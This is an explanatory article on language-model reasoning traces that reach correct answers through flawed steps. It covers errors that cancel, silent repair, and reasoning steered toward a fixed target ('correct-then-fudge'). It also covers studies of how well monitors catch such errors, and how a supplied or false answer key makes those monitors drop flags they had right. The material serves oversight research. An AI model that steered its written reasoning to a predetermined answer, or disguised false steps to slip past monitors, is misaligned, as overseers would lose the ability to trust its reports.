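# Detecting offsetting errors in AI reasoning that reaches a correct answer

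## How errors can cancel and leave the answer correct

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some working before they answer. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A component is an intermediate claim or number in the trace that is used to reach the answer. The total is the final answer or figure that the components produce.

A total can be right even when some of its components are wrong. This can happen when one wrong number pushes the total up and another pushes it down by the same amount. Errors that cancel in this way, by luck or by design, are compensating misstatements ("misstatement" is the auditor's word for a wrong figure in a company's accounts).

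A flawed-but-correct trace is any trace with a correct answer and at least one false step, so the class includes more than traces with offsetting errors. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such solutions into six types, and one of its examples has only a single error. The solution computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|, which is 5 either way, so the answer is correct without a second error to cancel the first.

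Anyone who wants to oversee an AI system by reading its reasoning has to deal with both kinds. A monitor is a model or person that reads a trace and flags errors in it. A monitor that only checks the answer against an answer key passes every flawed trace that reaches the correct answer.

### Three questions about one solution

Three questions about a solution are easy to run together:

1. Is the answer right?
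2. Is each step true?
3. Did the steps produce the answer?

An answer key is enough to check the final answer, but checking the steps requires a definition of a false step, and researchers define it differently. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, accept the reasoning only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it, so a guess or a logical gap fails the whole solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, look for the earliest step that contains a false claim, and found one in 24 of the 237 physics solutions they studied that also had a correct answer. They don't count a missing derivation as an error, but they do count a false side remark, even if no later step depends on it. The two papers' counts of flawed solutions therefore aren't directly comparable.

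A step may also do correct arithmetic on a number that was already wrong, which makes it unclear whether the step should count as correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids this question by cutting each trace after its first incorrect step. The resulting data is clean, but it can't be used to study cancellation, because the second, offsetting error comes after the cut. Labeling only the first false step has the same limit, since it shows that a trace contains an error but not whether a later error offsets it.

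Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this as a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. If information from the prompt reaches the answer without passing through the written reasoning, the steps may be true and orderly but irrelevant to how the answer was produced. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask that each step matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depend on the steps, the trace disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning be sound. They relax the demand for soundness because a model can reason badly and write that reasoning down accurately, which means a false step can still be faithful.

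Papers use "faithful" in different ways. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls reasoning text faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is closer to whether the steps are true.

### An estimate with two wrong numbers

Suppose someone asks a model how much electricity a region's electric vehicles draw from chargers in a year. The figures below are invented, with energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh).

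| | True value | Value in the trace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Charges per vehicle per year | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| kWh per charge | 20 | 10 | ½ |
| Total, kWh per year | 500 million | 500 million | 1 |

The multiplication is correct in both columns. The trace may even be faithful, if the model did multiply those three numbers. A utility that needs only the yearly total can safely use the distorted estimate.

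A planner who takes the vehicle count from the trace and allows one public charger for every ten vehicles would order 100,000 chargers for a region that needs 50,000, and nothing in the total would reveal the mistake. An engineer who takes the energy per charge from the same trace would be wrong by a factor of two in the other direction. Whether reuse does harm depends on which values are used together. If every vehicle charges once on the same night, the demand is the number of vehicles times the kWh per charge, and the errors cancel again, giving 10 million kWh with either the trace's values or the correct ones.

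### What a check on the total leaves open

Take a total that is a sum of n components, T = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, and let the trace contain xᵢ + eᵢ in place of each xᵢ. The reported total is then T plus the sum of the errors, so it is right exactly when

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ = 0.

For a product, T = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, write each reported value as rᵢxᵢ. The total is right exactly when the ratios multiply to 1. If they are all positive, that is the same as

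log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log rₙ = 0.

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so whatever holds for additive errors also holds for multiplicative ones on the log scale. In the vehicle estimate, the errors cancel because log 2 + log 1 + log ½ = 0. Sign errors need separate treatment because a negative ratio has no real logarithm, but an even number of them also cancels. Yeadon and colleagues found a naturally occurring case in a physics derivation, where a model put the same stray factor into two parts of a formula. The factor was a Jacobi symbol, a quantity from number theory that here equals +1 or −1, so its two copies multiplied to 1.

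Each condition is one equation in n unknowns, so n − 1 of the errors can take any value if the last is eₙ = −(e₁ + … + eₙ₋₁). A check on the total therefore fixes one combination of the components and leaves n − 1 free. With three components, the vehicle count and the number of charges can take any positive values, provided the energy per charge is 500 million kWh divided by their product. Ten million vehicles that charge once a year at 50 kWh would also pass. Every further check on a different combination removes one more degree of freedom, which is why an independent value for even one component is useful.

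The count assumes that the total responds to every component. Where it doesn't, as when a sign error in x disappears in |x|, a single error can leave the total correct. Also, n − 1 measures what a check on the total permits, not what is likely. Such a check permits the ten million vehicles, for example, but common sense rules them out. Independent errors seldom cancel exactly, but they often cancel partly. If n independent errors have typical size s and no bias in either direction, they add up to about s√n, well below sn. A total that is nearly correct despite several errors can therefore easily be due to chance. An exact match is more suspicious when the figure could have taken thousands of values, but chance can easily produce a correct yes-or-no answer.

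### Luck, repair and steering

Flawed-but-correct traces have three origins, and telling them apart takes different evidence in each case.

Errors sometimes cancel by luck, without any process steering the reasoning toward the answer. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4, the correct value, by striking out the 6 in the numerator and denominator. The same trick reduces 16/65 to 1/5, but the fraction is about 0.246. This suggests testing a method by rerunning it on other inputs, where a lucky cancellation will usually fail. New inputs would never expose the Jacobi factor above, because it squares to one for every input on which the formula makes sense.

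A model can also make an error and later repair it. The repair may be open, with a line that withdraws the mistake, or silent. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a trace gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later adds up the sides using 13, without comment. The errors don't cancel here, because the 16 never reaches the total. A reader can find such a repair from the text alone by checking whether any later step uses each value. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used an evaluator model to do this, separating faulty steps that nothing later uses, those that the model silently corrects, and those whose wrong result carries into later steps.

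The frequency of silent repair is unsettled. Barez and colleagues describe it as frequent in multi-step mathematics and cite Arcuschin and colleagues, who are much more cautious in their appendix. Their evaluator flagged at most about 2 percent of the correct responses for any model and dataset, and they concluded that they had no evidence of silent repair except where the model had probably seen the question in training. In those cases, the model may have reached the correct answer by remembering it.

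Planting an error gives more control. Yee and colleagues changed one number in a correct trace and had the model continue from there. Sometimes the model recovered openly, by identifying the mistake, and sometimes silently, by reaching the right answer without mentioning it. Raising the number by 101 instead of 1 made GPT-4 recover openly more often and silently less often, whereas for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 it mostly increased silent recoveries. These models are long out of date, but the same procedure can be used on newer ones.

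The remaining origin is steering. The model has an answer in advance, from memory, from the prompt or because someone wants it, and changes a step so that the reasoning reaches that answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) documents this in models instructed to write reasoning that ends in a given wrong answer. In one case the model correctly derived 18, then revised the computation for no reason to get 36. In another it solved for 10, then subtracted something to get 4. The paper calls this "correct-then-fudge". If the model had made an earlier mistake and the target were correct, the same fudge would produce compensating misstatements. For example, a model that has doubled the vehicle count but remembers the answer of 500 million from a published report can reach it by halving the energy per charge.

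If a model steers its reasoning toward a target answer, changing the target should change the reasoning. For example, if we told the model that the answer is 600 million, a steered trace might now contain 12 kWh per charge, while a trace whose errors cancelled by chance would have no reason to change. Mang and colleagues instead made a model answer with no working and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates. It was for 83 percent of the problems where the solution had jumped abruptly to a correct result, compared with 63 percent for the other flawed types. The difference is consistent with steering, but 63 percent is a high baseline. The test shows that a shortcut was available, but not whether the model took it.

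Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the trace off at each point and force the model to answer there. Their score is the average, over all the cuts, of how far the probability of the final answer differs from its value after the full trace. A score near zero means that the answer was settled before the reasoning began. If a flawed trace ends in a correct answer, a score near zero is evidence against luck, because the flawed steps did not produce the answer. Their second measure tests whether an outside model reaches the same answer from the trace with and without seeing the question. The distorted vehicle estimate should pass this test easily, since multiplying its three numbers gives 500 million.

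Selecting only traces with correct answers can make errors look steered even when they are independent. Among those traces, an overstated vehicle count will repeatedly appear with an understated energy per charge, because the selection excludes traces whose errors did not offset. A test for steering therefore has to include traces with wrong answers.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

One consequence, as the planner's case showed, is that people reuse components of the calculation. Another is that the method fails on the next problem. Suppose the region gains 100,000 vehicles and someone updates the estimate using the trace's figures of 50 charges and 10 kWh. They would add 50 million kWh when the true increase is 100 million, giving a new total of 550 million instead of 600 million.

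Training can also reinforce errors that cancel. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a question many times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, including any false steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, calls this reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a model can succeed "through flawed logic or fortunate errors".

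Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that the reward still favours sound reasoning on average. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts that are sound. Each attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To score an attempt, the training method subtracts the group average, μ = pα + (1 − p)β, from its reward and divides the result by the standard deviation σ. For a large enough group, sound attempts score (1 − p)(α − β)/σ on average and unsound ones −p(α − β)/σ, so training pushes towards sound reasoning as long as α exceeds β.

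The proof is valid, but the average it relies on hides flawed traces that reach the correct answer. Suppose half of all attempts are sound (p = 0.5), and that sound attempts reach the correct answer with probability α = 0.9 and unsound ones with probability β = 0.3. Unsound attempts then receive an average advantage of about −0.61, but this combines −1.22 for failures with +0.82 for flawed traces that reach the correct answer, the same as a sound and correct trace receives. The proof's assumption also weakens if a model can steer its reasoning to a remembered answer, because β then rises towards α and training favours sound reasoning less. Wen and colleagues concede that training can reinforce bad reasoning that gives right answers. In their own training run, most of the easier questions looked almost perfectly solved after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained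 flawed reasoning, according to their judge model. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 40 tasks with a reward for the answer only, and found that the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them.

### The comparison with accounting

Accountants have dealt with offsetting errors for much longer. Earnings, or profit, are revenue minus expenses, and they depend heavily on estimates. An accrual is the part of reported earnings that is not cash received or paid in the period. If a firm ships $100 of goods in December and collects the money in January, it counts the $100 in December, and all of it is accrual. A reserve is an amount a company sets aside in its accounts for an estimated future cost, such as unpaid insurance claims. If the company overstates one reserve by $5 million and understates another by the same amount, its earnings are unchanged even though both reserves are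 wrong.

Offsetting misstatements in accounts have the same structure as the errors in the vehicle estimate, and often someone wants the total to land on a particular number. Auditors have argued for decades over netting, which means judging several misstatements only by their combined effect, and over materiality, which is whether a misstatement would matter to a reasonable user of the accounts. They can check many of the components against invoices and bank statements, and can check estimates against later events, such as whether the January payment arrives. Readers of a reasoning trace have no comparable way to check an intermediate number once the answer is out. An accounting test needs a substitute for those records before it can work on AI reasoning, and we can only infer its value there until someone has tried it on AI text.

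## Physics solutions: what monitors miss when the answer is right

Some evidence about hidden errors already comes from AI text. Yeadon and colleagues measured how well monitors find a false step in a physics solution, and how much knowing the right answer helps them. They started with 228 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and kept those that needed no image, had an exact answer and took several steps of physical reasoning. They set nine aside for a pilot, dropped others that turned out to be ill-posed, and were left with 79.

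OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question once in numbered steps, producing 237 traces in total. The researchers planted no errors, so the models made every mistake on their own.

### Labelling the first false step

Each trace needed one label for whether the final answer is correct and another for the first numbered step, if any, that makes a false claim. Physicists labelled 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements between the human and AI labels without seeing which were which.

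The two sides agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6 percent of the traces they both labelled, and on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79.3 percent. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent expected by chance. The answer labels are therefore reliable, but the exact location of an error is often a matter of judgment.

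Models often try an approach, find that it fails and drop it. Annotators in the pilot disagreed over whether this is an error. The final rule allows failed attempts but counts any false claim made along the way as an error, even if the model later corrects it.

By these labels, 130 traces are clean, 83 have a wrong answer and an error in the reasoning, and 24 are flawed but correct. So of the 154 traces with a right answer, about one in six contains a false step.

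### What went wrong in the 24 traces

Most of the 24 errors did little harm. In eight traces, the error was part of an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it before the end. For example, a solution about a quantum channel gave a rank as 1, but several steps later calculated it as d and continued with that value. Seven more traces contained a false claim that the answer didn't depend on. In one, the question asked for the amplitude of a wave that had passed through a slab, and the model got the amplitude right but described the wave's phase wrongly.

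Another seven had a numerical or algebraic error but still reached the correct answer. The doubled Jacobi factor is one of these, and is the only published example in which two errors strictly cancel.

That leaves two traces with a false load-bearing step, meaning a step the argument needs to support the answer. In one, the question was what changes in a model of a violin when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last member of the parameter group (μ, a₂, f₂), the resonance frequency f₂, goes up or down. The AI model answered "down" because a₂ decreases, but a₂ is an amplitude, not the frequency in question. The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass, and a heavier object on the same spring vibrates more slowly.

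The other question came from the theory of extra dimensions. It asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14 (each eigenvalue belongs to one way in which a field can vibrate in the extra dimensions). The solution went wrong as follows:

1. It counted one eigenvalue at zero, which is right.
2. It argued from a symmetry that every other eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, which is false.
3. It used a wrong frequency in the rest of the estimate.
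4. It concluded that two more eigenvalues lie below 14, for a total of three.

The next two eigenvalues are in fact about 11.79 and 11.85. They aren't equal, but both are below 14, so the total is three. If the limit had been 11.8, the correct count would have been two. The model's argument could never have produced that count, because one plus a number of pairs is always odd. Rerunning the method on other inputs would expose this kind of luck.

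The study therefore provides little evidence about compensating misstatements in particular. It tests whether monitors notice false steps that the answer doesn't reveal, and most of those steps were harmless. Auditors have rules for deciding whether harmless errors should count.

### Monitors with and without the answer

Eight models served as monitors, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A monitor flagged a trace if it reported at least one false step. In the blind condition, monitors received the problem and the whole trace. In the certified condition, they also received the reference answer, labeled as known to be correct, and a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. In an intermediate condition, they received the same answer labeled as an unverified proposal.

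Recall is the share of flawed traces that a monitor flags. A monitor can score well on recall by flagging nearly everything, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did when it flagged 94.5 percent of all traces, including most of the clean ones. The main measure is therefore balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed, so a monitor that guesses scores 0.5.

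The eight monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637 in the blind condition, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. Splitting the traces by type casts doubt on whether this increase reflects much better checking of reasoning. The figures below for the two kinds of flawed trace are derived from published averages and are approximate.

| Type of trace | Number | Flagged blind | Flagged with certified answer |
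|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 130 | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| Wrong answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Flawed but correct | 24 | 52% | 44% |

Recall rose by 0.299 on traces with a wrong answer, where a monitor only has to notice that the trace's answer differs from the certified one. On flawed-but-correct traces, it changed by −0.083. Weighting the two changes by the number of traces gives

(83 × 0.299 − 24 × 0.083) / 107 ≈ 0.213,

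which is almost exactly the rise in recall over all 107 flawed traces (0.217; the monitors' sets of valid verdicts differ slightly). All of the gain in recall thus comes from traces with a wrong answer.

The 95 percent interval for the change of −0.083 runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the study doesn't prove that the certificate makes monitors worse at finding these errors. Yeadon and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole questions, because three traces about the same question aren't independent. The set is also small, with only 24 traces, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of them. The labellers could see the reference answer, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in traces that reached it, so some "clean" traces may be flawed.

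The table suggests that the certificate made monitors more lenient towards traces with correct answers, both flawed and clean, without making them much better at telling the two apart. Among these traces, the certificate reduced flags on flawed ones by about 8 percentage points and on clean ones by about 10. Balanced accuracy on them rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

Monitors also had to name the first false step. They flagged the trace and named the right step for 26.1 percent of the flawed traces when blind and for 37.9 percent with the certificate. Part of this gain remains after a correction for lucky guesses. However, the share of flawed traces in which monitors flagged a step after the true first error also rose, from 20.9 to 34.7 percent. That would happen if monitors started from the wrong conclusion and worked backwards, although the experiment can't show that they did.

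### A checker that never reads the working

Now consider a program that flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the answer key, and never reads anything else. It flags all 83 traces with a wrong answer and none of the 24 flawed-but-correct ones, so its recall is 83/107 ≈ 0.776. It passes all 130 clean traces. Its balanced accuracy is

(0.776 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.888.

This is higher than the monitors' average with the certificate (0.796) and the score of the best blind monitor, Fable 5 (0.844). But the program finds none of the errors that an answer key misses, and it can't locate any error.

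More generally, if w flawed traces have a wrong answer and f have a right one, such a program scores ½ × (w/(w + f) + 1). With f fixed at 24, the same program's score falls to 0.75 when w is also 24, and to 0.5 when w is 0. A high score on this kind of test may therefore mostly reflect how often the models that wrote the traces got the answer wrong. As models improve, wrong answers become rarer and the score becomes a worse guide.

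### Swapping the certificate

The comparison so far is between different traces, and flawed traces that reach a correct answer might contain subtler errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the trace the same and changed only the certified answer. They used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because they couldn't turn off the randomness in its output.

They first took 82 traces with a wrong answer and told the monitors that this answer was known to be correct. Flagging was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate (95 percent interval 0.602 to 0.711) and 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, so the monitors would have done better with no answer.

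The false certificate even led monitors to drop flags that had been exactly right. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the right step when blind and also gave a valid verdict with both the true and the false certificate. Monitors passed the trace in 2 of these cases with the true certificate and in 98 with the false one.

The reverse experiment used 50 clean traces and replaced each certified answer with a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. Of the 199 new false alarms, 165 were about a step within the reasoning instead of the conclusion. A reader of those reports would see a specific criticism of a specific step, with no sign that it came from a mismatch in the answer.

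The false certificate also made stronger monitors flag fewer errors. Fable 5 flagged 83.3 percent of the wrong-answer traces when blind but 19.2 percent with the false certificate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 84.1 to 26.8 percent. This result depends much less on the disputed labels than the result for the 24 traces, because it only requires that the researchers correctly judged the final answers.

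### Is it rational to trust the certificate?

One could argue that the monitors responded correctly, because an error in the working is less likely when a reliable source confirms the answer. Yeadon and colleagues accept that using this evidence isn't necessarily irrational, but that leaves open how much it should change a monitor's judgment.

Of the 237 traces, 107 are flawed and 130 are clean, so the odds that a trace is flawed are 107 to 130. Once the answer is known to be right, the odds fall to 24 to 130. To conclude that an error is more likely than not, a monitor then needs evidence that is more than 130/24 ≈ 5.4 times as likely to appear in a flawed trace as in a clean one. If the monitor doesn't know whether the answer is right, the evidence only has to be more than 130/107 ≈ 1.2 times as likely.

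The average blind monitor's flags are weaker evidence than that. Among traces with a right answer, it flags flawed ones about 1.5 times as often as clean ones, producing roughly 12 correct flags and 45 false alarms. Discarding its flags on these traces would therefore reduce its total errors.

When blind, Fable 5 flagged about 5 of the 130 clean traces and, judging from its overall recall, roughly 9 of the 24 flawed-but-correct ones. It should therefore have kept most of its flags when told that the answer was right, but it dropped most of them when given a false certificate saying it was right. These counts are small and Fable 5 had no way of knowing the base rates, so this is only a rough argument that it trusted the certificate too much.

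The strength of evidence needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an error is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the evidence only has to be 5.4/4 ≈ 1.4 times as likely in a flawed trace as in a sound one, and even the average blind monitor's flags are worth keeping. An overseer looking for sabotage might well be in that position.

The reply also depends on the certificate being reliable, and answer keys for hard questions often aren't. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers they later used as true certificates. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues took 202 text-only physics questions from the same exam and had physicists review the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The reviewers blamed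 the benchmark for 86 of those failures.

The two counts measure different things, since the 86 include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong reference answers. The reviewers also disagreed at first on 24 of the 84 questions that two of them read. But some of the errors are easy to confirm. One question asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Such a ratio can't be negative, yet the reference answer was −√2 instead of the correct 2 − √2.

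A wrong answer key can create the false-certificate problem by accident. If a model reaches the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because the key was in its training data, the monitor has a certificate for a wrong conclusion.

### Related experiments

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have replicated the study or published a reply to it. Other work is relevant to its main claim, that a supplied answer changes how models judge reasoning.

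In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had earlier asked five models to mark AI-written answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The models' combined error, as a fraction of the available marks, was 0.127 with no solution to compare against, 0.083 with a correct one and 0.316 with a false one. Every model did worse with a false solution than with none, though they still mostly ranked good answers above bad ones.

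A similar effect appears outside physics. When an AI agent uses a software tool, it has to fill in values, such as the ID of a rental car, and developers can use another model to judge each value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, moved the source of a correct value out of the judge's view and left a wrong value visible. They measured how reliably four judges scored correct values higher than wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Each judge's result fell from at least 0.92 to at most 0.49. The researchers showed three of the judges the full history, and all three recovered.

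In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, in which judges disregard the reference. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to mark by them. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent because it often relied on its own knowledge instead. The newer GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. Judges therefore don't always defer to a reference. They may defer most when they have no firm answer of their own, as with very hard physics questions, but no experiment has yet directly compared this with cases where they do have one.

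A monitor can also work out the answer itself. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, altered mathematics problems or their solutions so that the reasoning was flawed but still reached the answer. They removed a premise or a step, shuffled the steps, or made the argument circular. Nine models graded the solutions without an answer key. Every model solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems, but the best grader, Fable 5, caught only 83.4 percent of the flawed solutions, and GPT-5 caught 51.6 percent. A comparison group of 195 people solved 80.8 percent of an easier set and caught 74.5 percent of the flaws in it.

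The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. To test whether the answer drove the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four smaller models had accepted and added one to the final answer. This changed between 50 and 87 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model. The reasoning stayed the same, so the correct answer had contributed to the models accepting flawed solutions.

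These figures don't carry over directly to the physics traces. Models did worst when a step was missing, and people were close to chance on those cases too, but under the labelling rule for the physics traces a missing step isn't an error. Still, the mathematics experiment shows that hiding the key from a monitor isn't enough to make it ignore the answer.

### Keeping the answer from the monitor

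There are two good reasons to test monitors without the correct answer. First, an overseer often won't have it. People have less need of an AI when they already know the answer, and a monitor that has to stop a process midway can't wait for one. Second, the answer key and the monitor are more useful as separate checks. A program can compare answers against the key, so the monitor is needed only for errors that this comparison misses.

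Suppose a trace fails if its answer is wrong or a blind monitor flags it. On the physics traces, the average monitor would catch about 12 of the 24 hidden errors, in addition to the 83 that the answer key already catches, but it would also flag 34.5 percent of the clean traces. The combined balanced accuracy would be about 0.77, compared with 0.888 for the key alone. With Fable 5 as the monitor, it would be about 0.91. These figures are calculated from the published rates, not measured in a separate experiment, but they show that a monitor needs a low false-alarm rate before it adds much to an answer key.

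Another option is to show the answer late. Yeadon and colleagues had monitors give a blind verdict, then revealed the certified answer and let them revise. This method was best at naming the right step, at 41.8 percent, but it also led monitors to withdraw correct flags. After subtracting the withdrawals that happened when the researchers only asked monitors to reconsider, revealing the answer removed 41.4 percent of the flags on clean traces and 18.9 percent of those on traces that contained errors but reached the correct answer. Overseers who use this method should keep the blind verdict on record, since a withdrawn flag on a correct answer may have been right.

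The researchers also tried hiding the trace's own conclusion by showing the solution one step at a time and asking for a verdict on each step. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the ordinary blind condition. One problem is that false alarms add up. If a monitor wrongly flags each sound step with independent probability q, it flags a clean trace of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 40 percent for ten steps when q is 5 percent. The monitor also can't see later steps that might show what an earlier one meant.

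Warnings seem to be of limited help. The certified condition already included one, and recall on the 24 traces didn't improve. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had to decide whether documents were up to date and could consult a record. When a warning said that the record might be incomplete, three judges caught most or all of the errors they had been missing, but their false alarms rose back to about the level without the record. The warning made them rely on the record less without making them better at weighing it.

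Ma and colleagues' method may be more promising. They had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and where it came from. In the test with the hidden source, this raised the judges' scores to between 0.984 and 0.996. The equivalent for a reasoning trace would be to derive important intermediate values independently and compare them with the trace, for example by looking up the number of electric vehicles in a region before reading the trace's estimate. This application to reasoning traces is inferred from results on tool calls, and an independently derived value can also be wrong. In the same study, three of the four judges often accepted wrong values when the accompanying text agreed with them.

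A monitor can only check what the model has written down. Physics teaching has a similar problem. In *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016) had 43 graduate teaching assistants grade sample student solutions. In this kind of exercise, *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students* (2016) found that assistants marking a quiz gave a higher score to a terse solution that might be hiding mistakes than to a detailed one whose mistakes cancelled out. *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021) reports that a semester of training and teaching made no significant difference to how assistants graded.

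Unlike many of the AI monitors, the assistants penalised the visible mistakes, but the student who showed less work still scored higher. A monitor that counts false claims but not missing derivations gives a model the same advantage for leaving derivations out. Developers who train models on their final answers may also reinforce the hidden errors.

None of the errors in the physics study was written to deceive a monitor. A model trying to hide a false step could make it look routine or leave it out, so the recall of about 52 percent on traces with flawed reasoning but correct answers is weak evidence of how often a blind monitor would catch deliberate deception.

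## Mathematics solutions: right answers from broken steps

Flawed reasoning produces a larger share of the right answers in competition mathematics than in the physics traces, and one likely cause is how developers train models. Wen and colleagues proved that rewarding only the final answer favours sound reasoning on average, but their proof compares sound attempts with unsound ones, so it applies only when the model produces both. When a model can't yet solve a problem properly, all its attempts are unsound, and the reward can only favour those that reach the right answer by luck.

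Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, with a reward for correct final answers. On 32 test problems, the trained model reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts per problem, but never by sound reasoning. If these had been training problems, every reward on them would have gone to a flawed solution.

Larger models also produced flawed solutions to these problems. With one attempt at each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 29 right answers, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and the smaller o4-mini got 25, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. Both models date from 2025, and the researchers picked the problems because they invite flawed solutions, so these aren't general rates.

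### Six kinds of flaw

To find out what goes wrong, Mang and colleagues took four of the trained model's solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read them and drafted a list of ways in which bad reasoning had led to a right answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then judged each solution and either assigned it a type from the list or described a new one. The final list has six types:

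| Type | What happens | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The solution divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 | 26% |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 | 17% |
| Overgeneralization | The solution tests a few cases and declares a rule for all of them | 21 | 16% |
| Miracle step | A right value appears that nothing before it supports | 21 | 16% |
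| Unverified assumption | The solution assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the case that matters happens to be | 18 | 14% |
| Irrelevant error | A mistake doesn't change the answer | 15 | 11% |

Many of these are gaps in the argument, not false numbers. Errors that cancel can appear under two of the headings, irrelevant errors and numerical coincidences. The count of irrelevant errors includes offsetting pairs but doesn't separate them from single mistakes that made no difference. One of the numerical coincidences is a clearer case. A contest problem asked for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. The solution found 9/20 instead of 7/22 but still got the correct sum, 29, because its numerator was 2 too high and its denominator 2 too low.

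In another case, the problem gave a point's position after six rounds of a three-part move and asked where it had started. The model undid one part of the move at a time but counted each part as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds of this move bring any point back to where it was, so undoing two gives the same answer as undoing six. Rerunning the method on new inputs might not expose the mistake. If the problem had asked about 9 or 12 rounds, the model would have undone 3 or 4 and still been right, though with 4 rounds its answer would have been wrong.

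Flaws are more common on harder problems. People labelled a larger sample of solutions from this model and a second one described below. They found flawed reasoning in 14 percent of right answers on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, and in 53 percent on OlympiadBench.

The researchers also used Gemini as a judge for runs too large to label by hand. On solutions that people had labeled, it caught 295 of the 304 flawed ones but also flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones. Its catch rate was much higher than that of the physics monitors on flawed-but-correct traces. This may be partly because its instructions listed the six types with examples and told it to explain why a wrong method had still given the right answer. The annotators could also consult large models, which may have brought their labels closer to Gemini's.

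### Miracle steps

A miracle step is a jump to a correct expression or value without a valid derivation. In one solution, the model wrote an equation of the form

a + b + c + d − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 3600

and solved it to get x = −827. The next step gives x = 73, the right answer. Working backwards from −827, a + b + c + d must be 2,024. With that sum, x is 73 only if the right-hand side is 900, but the model never changed the 3,600.

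A monitor doesn't need an answer key to catch this, because the two values of x contradict each other. If the model had left out the −827, the monitor would have had to solve the equation itself. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often reproduces such answers from its training data. The next section covers whether written steps cause an answer or only accompany it.

### A reward for the working

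Mang and colleagues then changed the reward. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric, which had to accept any valid method and give points for specific steps such as checking that an operation is allowed or stating why one line follows from another. A second small model learned to imitate Gemini's marks, and its mark, divided by ten, became the reward. A solution with the right answer but a gap in its reasoning now earned less than a complete one.

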